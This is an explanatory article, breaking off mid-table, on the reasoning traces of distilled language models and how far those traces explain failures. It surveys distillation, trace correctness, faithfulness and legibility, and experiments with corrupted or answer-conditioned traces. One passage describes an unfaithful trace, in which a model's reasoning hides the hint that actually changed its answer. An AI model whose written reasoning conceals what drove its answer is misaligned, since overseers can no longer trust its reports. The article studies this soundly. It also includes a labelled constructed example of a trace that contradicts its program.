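# Reasoning traces of distilled reasoning models and their use in failure analysis

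## Reasoning traces and distilled models

A reasoning trace is the text that some language models write before they answer a question. A distilled reasoning model is a smaller language model that learned to write such text by training on the traces of a larger one. Traces run from a few lines to many pages. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read its traces, cut them short, edit them or count their words, and people often do so to find out why an answer was wrong. In code generation, for example, a few tests can show that a program fails, and the trace seems the obvious place to find out why. How well a trace can explain a failure depends partly on how the model produces it.

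### Tokens, tags and left-to-right generation

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on a text that is now one token longer. For a question $x$, a trace $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and an answer $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the probability of the whole output is a product of such steps:

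$$P(t,a\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(a_j\mid x,t,a_{<j})$$

Here $t_{<i}$ stands for the trace tokens before position $i$, and $a_{<j}$ for the answer tokens before position $j$. The second product is the one that matters for failure analysis. The model writes the answer with the whole trace in its input, so every answer token can depend on the trace. If the trace contains an intermediate result, the model can use it without recomputing it. The formula permits this influence but does not require it, so the answer probabilities might be nearly the same with a different trace or with none. Experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

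The model also cannot go back and delete a mistake, so when a trace takes a wrong turn and then corrects itself, the wrong passage stays in the input along with the correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that presented DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, includes a trace in which the model interrupts a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to reading such a line as a sudden insight. They argue that the only difference in the computation after the "aha" is that the input contains one more token. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" to "reasoning trace". "Reasoning trace" is the common term, however, and need not imply that the text resembles human reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues do not dispute that models perform better on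 many tasks when they write this text, but they question what a reader can infer from it.

Opening and closing think tags separate the trace from the final answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with a prompt that asks for the reasoning inside the tags and the answer after them, and it rewarded outputs that followed this format. The Qwen team at Alibaba uses the same tags. Its Qwen3 models can also skip the trace, in which case an empty pair of tags comes before the answer, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

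Whoever runs the model can also write text into its reasoning trace. NVIDIA's page for one of the distilled models repeats DeepSeek's advice to start every output with the opening tag so that the model writes a trace. In the Qwen team's method, when a trace reaches a length set by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the solution has to come now, followed by the closing tag. The model then answers from the trace so far. The Qwen team says it did not explicitly train the models for this. The method works because the model computes the next token from inserted text in the same way as from text it generated.

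On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of trace on average, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that writes no separate trace, averaged 711 tokens for its entire output.

### Teacher, student and score

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's parameters to make each next token of existing texts more probable. A student trained this way on the teacher's texts is trained to reproduce the teacher's wording, including every "wait". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. On-policy distillation combines elements of both, since the student generates the text and the teacher supplies the training signal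 on it.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt per task. Because the software draws tokens at random, one attempt may succeed where the next one fails, so a single run is a noisy measurement. DeepSeek therefore samples $k$ responses to each question and computes

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and averages the result over the questions. For LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, DeepSeek sets $k$ to 8. A model whose program passes the tests in two of eight responses gets 0.25 for that problem. The content of the trace does not enter into it.

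### Which models are distilled

The best-known family of distilled reasoning models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama series, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, about 600,000 of which were reasoning problems. They used supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. They write that reinforcement learning could have improved the distilled models substantially, but that they wanted to show what distillation achieves without it.

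| Student | Starting model | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 57.5 |

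The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.9 percent on the same benchmark, and GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, scored 32.9 percent. The smallest student is much weaker at programming than GPT-4o, while the two largest come fairly close to DeepSeek-R1. The results of a study of "the distilled models" can therefore mean quite different things depending on which students it used.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B are easy to confuse. Both were trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, but they had different teachers. According to DeepSeek's model card, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was distilled from the chain of thought (another term for the trace) of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B on the outputs of a larger Qwen3 model, then used on-policy distillation to bring its token probabilities closer to that teacher's.

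The other small Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were also distilled, as was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen team trained its flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, in a four-stage process that included RL. A reader therefore needs the model's size to tell whether a Qwen3 study used a distilled model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) makes the same distinction. It classes Qwen3-8B and two of the R1-Distill models as distilled, and separates them from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained with RL.

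Open R1's model card for *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes another student model, trained on 350,000 verified DeepSeek-R1 traces. The Qwen team used its two-phase procedure again for the small Qwen3-VL models, which also take images as input (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The R1-Distill models and Qwen3-8B are old by the standards of late 2026, and they were small even when they were released. The largest R1 student has about a tenth of its teacher's 671 billion parameters. Researchers still use these models because the weights are public and the full reasoning traces can be read. The DeepSeek team released its students partly to support such research. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026) still gives a section to DeepSeek-R1 and its students.

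Closed models give researchers less to analyze. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes provides a cleaned-up summary instead. The summary may omit the step where an error arose, and nobody outside the company can edit the hidden trace to see whether the answer changes. Small open models are therefore more convenient to study, but a result from a distilled model with seven billion parameters may not hold for a much larger model, which has to be tested separately.

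### Correct, faithful, legible

People who call a trace "good" can mean several things, and the differences matter once the trace has to explain a failure.

A reasoning trace is correct if its statements are true and its inferences are valid. In one training example that DeepSeek published, the task is to find a positive integer $n$ for which $n^4+289$ is a perfect square. The trace factors 289 as $17^2$, arrives at $n=12$, and confirms that $12^4+289=145^2$. If the trace had stated that $17^2=279$ but continued with 289, the answer would still be 12, but the trace would contain a false statement. The reward that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would not have penalized this error, because it covered only the final answer and the format. Kambhampati and colleagues note more generally that training that checks only answers comes with "no guarantees of trace correctness".

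A reasoning trace is faithful if it includes what determined the answer. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question but switch to C when someone adds that a professor favours C. Its trace might then derive C without mentioning the professor. If C is correct, every line of that derivation can be true, yet the trace still omits the reason the answer changed. Kambhampati and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' answers are not always faithful to their traces.

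A trace is legible if a human reader can follow it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. They also tried RL with and without this reward on the 7B Qwen student. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, the mathematics score stayed about the same, and the coding score dropped slightly. This is a small difference in one model, but it suggests that the most readable traces do not always accompany the best code. A trace in fluent English can also contain a false claim or omit something that influenced the answer, such as a professor's remark in the prompt.

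### A program that does not match its trace

In code generation, the same program often appears twice, first as a draft in the trace and then in the final answer. In a typical case, another of DeepSeek's published training examples, the task is to write a small Python class that stores words with their definitions. The trace contains a draft of the three methods, a manual check of the lookups for "Apple" and "Banana", and a brief consideration of empty strings. The final answer, after the closing tag, repeats the code and adds an explanation.

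Left-to-right generation does not guarantee that a model's thinking agrees with the summary that follows it. When the Qwen team assembled the first reasoning examples for its flagship models, it removed responses in which the two were inconsistent, so it evidently expected some inconsistencies.

Here is a constructed example of such a mismatch (no model produced it). The task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, or `None` if there is no such value. The trace reads:

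> I need the second-largest distinct value. The simplest way is to sort the list from largest to smallest and take the second element. Let me try [5, 5, 3]. It is already sorted, and the second element is 5. But the answer should be 3, because 5 counts only once. So I should remove duplicates before sorting. Then [5, 5, 3] becomes [5, 3], and the second element is 3, which is correct.

The trace stops there, and the final answer is this program:

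```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums, reverse=True)[1]
```

The function correctly returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`, but it returns 5 instead of 3 for `[5, 5, 3]`. It should return `None` for `[4]`, but it raises an error because the sorted list has no second element.

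## How a student model learns to write traces

A student model can pick up a mismatch like the one in `second_largest` from its training data. If a teacher wrote that trace and program, and a developer used the pair as a training example, supervised fine-tuning would make the student more likely to produce both the correct remark about removing duplicates and the code that leaves them in. The number of such pairs in the training data depends on how the developer picks problems and filters the teacher's outputs. It is less clear how much harm they do, because experimental results on what a student learns from a trace differ quite a lot.

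### From contest problems to training examples

DeepSeek removed traces that ended in a wrong answer before training its student models. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) describes this kind of selection as standard. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) document the whole procedure for code in *OpenCodeReasoning* and release the data.

The NVIDIA team collected programming-contest questions from four public collections and removed exact duplicates, leaving 28,904. To keep test problems out of the training data, they found the most similar benchmark problem for each question and used two language models to check the close pairs. They then read the 90 suspicious cases themselves and found no paraphrases.

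Next they sampled many solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1, inserting the opening think tag so that every response began with a trace. They capped responses at 16,000 tokens. They kept responses that had a complete trace between the tags, followed by a code block that a parser accepted as valid syntax. They also dropped the few responses with a code block inside the trace. This left 736,712 Python examples, about 25 per question.

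These checks remove any response that hits the cap while still inside its trace, because it has no closing tag. Every trace the student sees therefore comes to an end. None of the checks runs the program, so code with valid syntax and a wrong result passes.

Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these examples. The best student at each size scored 51.3 (7B), 59.4 (14B) and 61.8 percent (32B) on LiveCodeBench. In the same evaluation, the same-size R1-Distill-Qwen models scored 38.0, 51.3 and 58.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.6 percent. Both families learned from DeepSeek-R1 by supervised fine-tuning alone, but DeepSeek's samples were not all programming problems, so the gap mostly reflects the choice and number of examples.

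### The training loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a single number, the loss. For one training example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the product given earlier, with the teacher's tokens and the student's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(a_j\mid x,t,a_{<j})$$

Each term in the loss is small if the student gives a high probability to the token that the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. No term depends on whether a statement is true or a program works, so a false line in the teacher's trace counts the same as a true one. Most of the terms come from the trace because it is much longer than the answer. With 8,000 tokens of trace and 400 tokens of program, the trace accounts for 95 percent of them.

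During this training the student only ever continues the teacher's text. On a new problem it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and the training data may contain no trace that recovers from them. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. One common form of the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\Big\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\Big)\right]$$

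Here $y$ is the student's complete output, both trace and answer, and $P_T$ is the teacher's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. Other versions swap the two distributions or use a related measure.

Suppose the student writes that $17^2=279$. Supervised fine-tuning prepares it for this only if the teacher made a similar mistake in the training data. In on-policy distillation, the teacher processes the student's incorrect line and assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps a high one to "wait", and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The loss still doesn't measure correctness, so if the teacher would continue from the wrong square without correcting it, the student learns to do the same.

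### Keeping only the programs that pass

Since the loss does not depend on whether the code is correct, it seems sensible to run every program and train only on the ones that work. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on the part of their data that came with tests, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the student.

| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
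| Programs that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Programs that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Filtering out failed programs lowered the LiveCodeBench score by seven points, but the filtered set is only a third of the size of the full one, which could explain the drop by itself. Failed programs also made better training data than an equal number of working ones. This doesn't show that students learn more from broken code, because the two sets contain different questions. DeepSeek-R1 solves 98.5 percent of the easy problems on LiveCodeBench and 37.4 percent of the hard ones, so keeping only working programs removes a larger share of the hard problems. Ahmad and colleagues checked the difficulty levels and found that the failed programs did belong to harder questions.

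The experiment does show that a trace ending in a failing program can still be worth training on. Such a trace may analyse the problem correctly for several pages and then get one index wrong.

*The Valley of Code Reasoning*, a study of two small models that did not originally write long traces, also found that it made no difference whether the outputs in the training data were correct. The valley is in accuracy on contest problems, which first fell as the amount of distillation data grew, then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. With low to medium-low amounts of data, the students gained more from easy questions than from hard ones. Ahmad and colleagues got their largest gains from adding varied and difficult questions, but they used between 25,000 and 736,000 examples, so the two results may apply to different stages of training. A student with little distillation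 data may therefore be worse at programming than the model it started from, and its failures then partly reflect unfinished training.

In mathematics, too, distillation can work without the filter. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on one DeepSeek-R1 response to each of 920 problems from past years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. DeepSeek-R1 had answered 85.4 percent of them correctly, so about 134 of the training examples were wrong. The student's score on the 2024 contest still rose from 16.8 to 61.2 percent.

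### Tracing a sentence to the teacher

So few examples are unlikely to have taught the student much new mathematics, but they changed how it writes. Hu and colleagues counted words and found that the student used "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as DeepSeek-R1 does. The base model hardly used these words before distillation, and neither did versions of it that other teams had trained with RL alone. When the researchers blocked such words, the student's score dropped only moderately. Students also learn to write traces of similar length to the teacher's. The 32B model trained on OpenCodeReasoning writes about as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1 on easy, medium and hard problems.

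Counting words gives an overall picture of style. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed provenance tracing to study individual sentences. They split a distilled model's answers to test questions into sentences and fed the same text to the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled model itself. Each model computed the probability of each sentence given everything before it, without generating new text.

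For a sentence of $K$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, they use the geometric mean:

$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right)$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6. Averaging keeps long sentences from looking improbable merely because they are long, and working with whole sentences avoids mismatches when the teacher and student split text into different tokens.

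Call the three results $p_T$ (teacher), $p_S$ (original student) and $p_D$ (distilled model). If all three lie within 0.1 of one another, the sentence counts as "shared". Otherwise the label depends on the gap between teacher and original student. If $p_T$ exceeds $p_S$ by more than a threshold $\beta$, it is a "teacher" sentence, and if $p_S$ exceeds $p_T$ by more than $\beta$, it is a "student" sentence. The remaining sentences are "boosted": teacher and original student give them similar probabilities, but the distilled model's probability is different and usually higher. Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for each model and benchmark so that the categories overlapped as little as possible. Here are some invented values, with $\beta=0.1$:

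| Sentence | $p_S$ | $p_T$ | $p_D$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So the sum is 12." | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Shared |
| "First, let me restate what the input looks like." | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Teacher |
| "Let me check this with a small case." | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Boosted |
| "Step 2: Simplify the expression." | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Student |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and LIMO-v2, a 32B student trained on only 800 examples. The questions came from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models restate the problem and make a plan. Most shared sentences carried out a step of the solution. The original students already did some of the checking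 and changing of direction, and distillation made it more frequent.

In the two smaller models, correct responses contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones, and incorrect responses contained more boosted sentences. In the 32B model, boosted sentences late in the trace correlated with correct answers instead. Distillation thus seems to strengthen some behaviors that a small student already had and that don't help it answer correctly. These are correlations, though, and question difficulty could explain them, because on an easy problem the student may both write like its teacher and get the answer right.

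After about 4,000 tokens, nearly everything that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote was labeled a teacher sentence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens of text. Beyond that length it presumably gives a low probability to almost any sensible sentence, so the label reflects the original student's limits as much as anything specific that the teacher passed on. When the researchers substituted a model that had not been the teacher, the share of teacher sentences fell, which suggests that the method detects a real relationship between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its teacher.

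They also used the method to choose training data. For each question they kept the response with the most teacher sentences, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with random choice. For a 4B student, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 58.7. Picking the longest response gave 57.9, so much of that gain may come from longer traces.

Provenance tracing can help someone looking for the cause of an error by suggesting whether a strange sentence reflects a pattern learned from the teacher or one the student already had. It cannot show whether the sentence is true or whether the answer depends on it. Liu and colleagues did not apply it to programming problems.

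### Training on traces that are false

False statements in training traces might do little damage if a student mostly learns a way of writing. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the structure of a long trace, with its reflection, backtracking and self-checks, is critical for learning, while the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Training on incorrect samples or deleting reasoning keywords hardly changed performance. Training on incorrect samples is a fairly mild test, however, because a teacher's failed attempt usually still contains many true statements about the right problem.

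Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went much further and trained models on traces from other problems. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. Each line of a trace records that the algorithm added a cell to its list or finished with one. A separate program can replay these lines and detect any illegal step, which nobody can do reliably for the prose of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In the "swapped" data, every maze kept its correct path but received the trace of a different maze.

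Models trained only on paths, without traces, solved 10.0 percent of mazes of the type used in training. Models trained with the right traces solved 79.9 percent, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3 percent. On a second type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the right traces gave 56.2 percent and the swapped ones 89.1 percent. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. Evidently the traces helped a great deal, but not by recording a search of the maze. It is still unclear why irrelevant traces help.

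Even the models trained on the right traces did not always follow the algorithm. On the first type of maze, 97.7 percent of their correct paths came with a valid trace. In a separate experiment with harder mazes than any in training, the figure was 51.8 percent. Trace length tracked difficulty well on the familiar type of maze but not at all on the unfamiliar one, so a long trace may reflect a pattern learned from the training data rather than a hard problem.

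These models differ greatly from a distilled language model, since they were trained only on mazes and their teacher is an algorithm. But Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same kind of data. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, did a related experiment with language models and questions in English. Both papers come from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, so they are not independent of each other.

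In Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. One passage lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A program writes the training trace from a two-step template. The first step names the type of question (here "during"), and the second quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For an incorrect trace, the program inserts a wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The final answer in the training example is correct in both versions.

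The students were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The questions came from CoTemp QA (questions about overlapping periods of time), Microsoft's MARCO (real search queries with web passages) and bAbI (simple reading exercises). The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

| Dataset, student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
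| CoTemp QA, Llama | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in three rows and lost in the other three. In four of the six rows, students that wrote no trace (first column) did better than students trained on correct traces. If correct traces don't help, there is little benefit to lose by using incorrect ones. Only Qwen on MARCO gained much from writing a trace, and there correct traces scored six points higher than incorrect ones. A larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.0 percent on CoTemp QA with correct traces, 79.3 percent with incorrect traces, and 82.9 percent when trained on answers alone.

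The paper's headline figure is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28 percent of test problems. It is not a figure to carry over to other models. The paper does not tie it to a dataset or a student, and it could be a share of all test questions or only of those with a correct trace. The more detailed results vary enormously. For Llama, a wrong answer followed a correct trace in 51.8 percent of cases on CoTemp QA, 94.8 percent on MARCO and 5.5 percent on bAbI. (These must be shares of the correct traces. On MARCO, Llama got a third of all answers right, so 94.8 percent of all answers cannot have been wrong.)

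The MARCO figures are the least reliable. Search queries often have answers that people can word in several ways, and Bhambri and colleagues give no rule for judging an answer correct. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 0 percent on both MARCO and bAbI. Training on answers alone then raised its bAbI score to 97.9 percent, so the initial 0 looks more like a formatting problem than a failure to understand simple stories. If they scored MARCO as strictly, some of the answers they marked wrong were probably right.

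Bhambri and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between correct traces and correct answers. But they ran this test on the students trained on incorrect traces. Those students had learned to put a right answer after a wrong trace, so the result is weak evidence about a student of DeepSeek-R1.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers tested legibility with 100 people recruited online, in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions: original DeepSeek-R1 traces, short summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or the correct two-step traces. Participants rated how well they could follow the trace on a scale from 1 to 5. Over six statements about clarity and consistency, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 3.39 and the two-step traces about 4.8. For mental demand, effort and frustration combined,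 where higher is worse, DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 4.59 and the two-step traces about 2.5.

The order was reversed when the traces were used as training data. In three of the four students tested, DeepSeek-R1's traces, which people found hardest to read, produced the highest accuracy, and the two-step traces produced the lowest. The ratings measure whether people felt they understood a trace, not whether they could find a mistake in it. A two-line trace is easy to read but leaves out most of the steps where a mistake could occur.

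The setting is narrow, and Bhambri and colleagues restrict their conclusions to this kind of question answering. They note that for many mathematics and code problems nobody can write a step-by-step procedure that works for every case. A trace for a programming problem may include a comparison of algorithms, a worked example and a revised draft, none of which fits a template with two slots.

### Traces written toward a known answer

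When a teacher cannot solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting traces pass any filter that checks only final answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how such traces affect a student and found that, in this case, how a trace was produced made a large difference.

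Qwen3-8B wrote two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, a blind one with only the problem in the prompt and an answer-conditioned one with the correct answer added and a request to arrive at it. Only traces with the right final answer were kept, and a separate copy of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on each set. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the model scored 95.2 percent before fine-tuning. It scored 95.1 percent after training on the blind traces and 78.9 percent after training on the answer-conditioned ones, a difference of 16.2 points. On the harder AIME problems, the difference was 27.2 points.

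The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut the blind traces to the same length and trained on those. The score stayed at 95.0. They also varied the instruction while leaving the answer in the prompt. The loss shrank from 16.2 to 4.3 points when the prompt asked the model to derive the solution before stating the answer, and to about one point with more neutral instructions. Most of the harm thus came from the request to argue toward the answer.

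Answer-conditioned traces tend to mention the answer early. It appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47.4 percent of them, compared with 26.6 percent of the blind traces. Lee and colleagues trained a student only on the answer-conditioned traces with early answers, and it scored 64.2 percent, while a student trained on blind traces for the same problems scored 94.0 percent. They then removed from each early-answer trace the line that first states the answer, about 1.4 percent of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8 percent, which closed over 80 percent of the gap between the two students.

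The researchers repeated the experiment with three of DeepSeek's student models, each of which learned from its own traces. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

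The two Qwen-based students scored 7.3 and 8.8 points lower than they did with blind traces. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 1.2 points lower, but it had become much worse with either set, so its result reflects poor training more than the effect of answer-conditioning. The last two rows each come from a single run.

The effect also appeared in code, where the traces were conditioned on the reference solution instead of the answer. After training on these traces, Qwen3-8B solved 58.8 percent of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.3 percent after training on blind traces. Every program in both training sets had passed its tests. It is unclear whether trace length played a part, because Lee and colleagues refer to a length-matched control for code in the main text but state in the limitations section that there was none. They found no loss on multiple-choice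 questions about general knowledge and science.

The student's own traces changed too. With no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its final answer early in 48.7 percent of cases, compared with 36.5 percent for the blind student. It learned to do this at least partly from its training data, so an early answer in its trace does not by itself show that the model had decided on the answer before reasoning about it.

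### Reinforcement learning after corrupted traces

Misra and colleagues put false steps into training traces and then tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for them. Their study has no teacher model. The traces are the worked solutions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the model is OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected wrong outputs from this model and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as a miscalculation, a wrong operator or a number with no source. Then they inserted one type at a time into correct solutions and carried the wrong value through all later steps. Varying the type and position of the error and the share of corrupted examples gave them 361 training sets, including the uncorrupted one.

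Scores are pass@2, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in two attempts. The model fine-tuned on clean data solved 43.6 percent, while those fine-tuned on data with every example corrupted averaged 13.8 percent. The models then went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same question against one another. Afterwards they reached about 60 percent regardless of their fine-tuning data, and the worst configuration ended 1.8 points below the one that started from clean data.

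More surprisingly, a few examples with false sums prepared a model for reinforcement learning better than a full set of correct solutions did. After reinforcement learning, a model first fine-tuned on eight three-line examples, which showed the format but contained sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored 69.3 percent. This compares with 60.7 percent for a model fine-tuned on the correct solutions and 35.0 percent for one with no fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of a trace from fine-tuning and learns to reason during reinforcement learning. They suspect that long training on one style of solution leaves the model less room to discover better ones.

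The title claims that reinforcement learning "unlearns" corrupted reasoning, but the scores measure only final answers. Valmeekam and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning on their maze models and also checked the traces. On mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of valid traces among its correct paths fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Better answers after reinforcement learning therefore don't prove that the written reasoning has become sounder.

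### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments corrupted different parts of the training examples. In the maze and question-answering studies, every training example has a correct final answer. Many of Misra and colleagues' examples also have a wrong final answer, and they compared the combinations of trace and answer. Fine-tuning on false traces with correct answers did the least damage, false traces with wrong answers did more, and correct traces with wrong answers did the most. So a large part of the fall to 13.8 percent comes from wrong answers or from answers that contradict their traces. The `second_largest` example has a correct trace and a faulty program, which is the most harmful combination, although nobody has shown that the order is the same for code.

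The consistency of the traces also affects accuracy. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in different proportions, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, but a fully swapped dataset did as well as a correct one or better. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to work out the path from the maze itself, while a model trained on mostly reliable traces learns to depend on them even though some are misleading. Distillation data from a real teacher resemble the mixed case more than either extreme.

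This may also explain why Lee and colleagues' traces did so much harm despite their correct answers. Unlike a trace from another maze, which contains nothing the model could copy into its path, an answer-conditioned trace contains the answer, often near the top. During training, the student can therefore lower its loss by copying the answer from an early line. On a new problem, the student still writes that line but has to guess what to put there. Removing this one line repaired most of the damage, which fits this explanation well.

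None of the code experiments isolates the effect of false statements in a trace. Ahmad and colleagues sorted examples by whether the program passed, and Lee and colleagues changed the prompt that produced the trace. Testing this effect would require keeping the question and the working program fixed and corrupting only the trace between them. Without such a test, a false claim in a student's coding trace could be inherited wording or the source of the bug, and the training data alone cannot show which.

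## How the answer depends on the trace

Experiments on the finished model can help separate inherited wording from the cause of an error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, ran several on three of DeepSeek's distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They removed the trace, recorded which parts of it the model drew on while writing the answer, and altered the model's internal values at single points in the trace to see whether the answer changed.

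### Answering without a trace

To remove the trace, the researchers replaced it with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, followed by the closing tag. The model then went straight to its answer. On MATH-500, traces raised accuracy by about 10 percent in the students and about 5 percent in the full DeepSeek-R1. Those runs drew tokens at random. When the software always picked the most probable token, the students' accuracy in percent was:

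| Model | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.1 | 77.5 |
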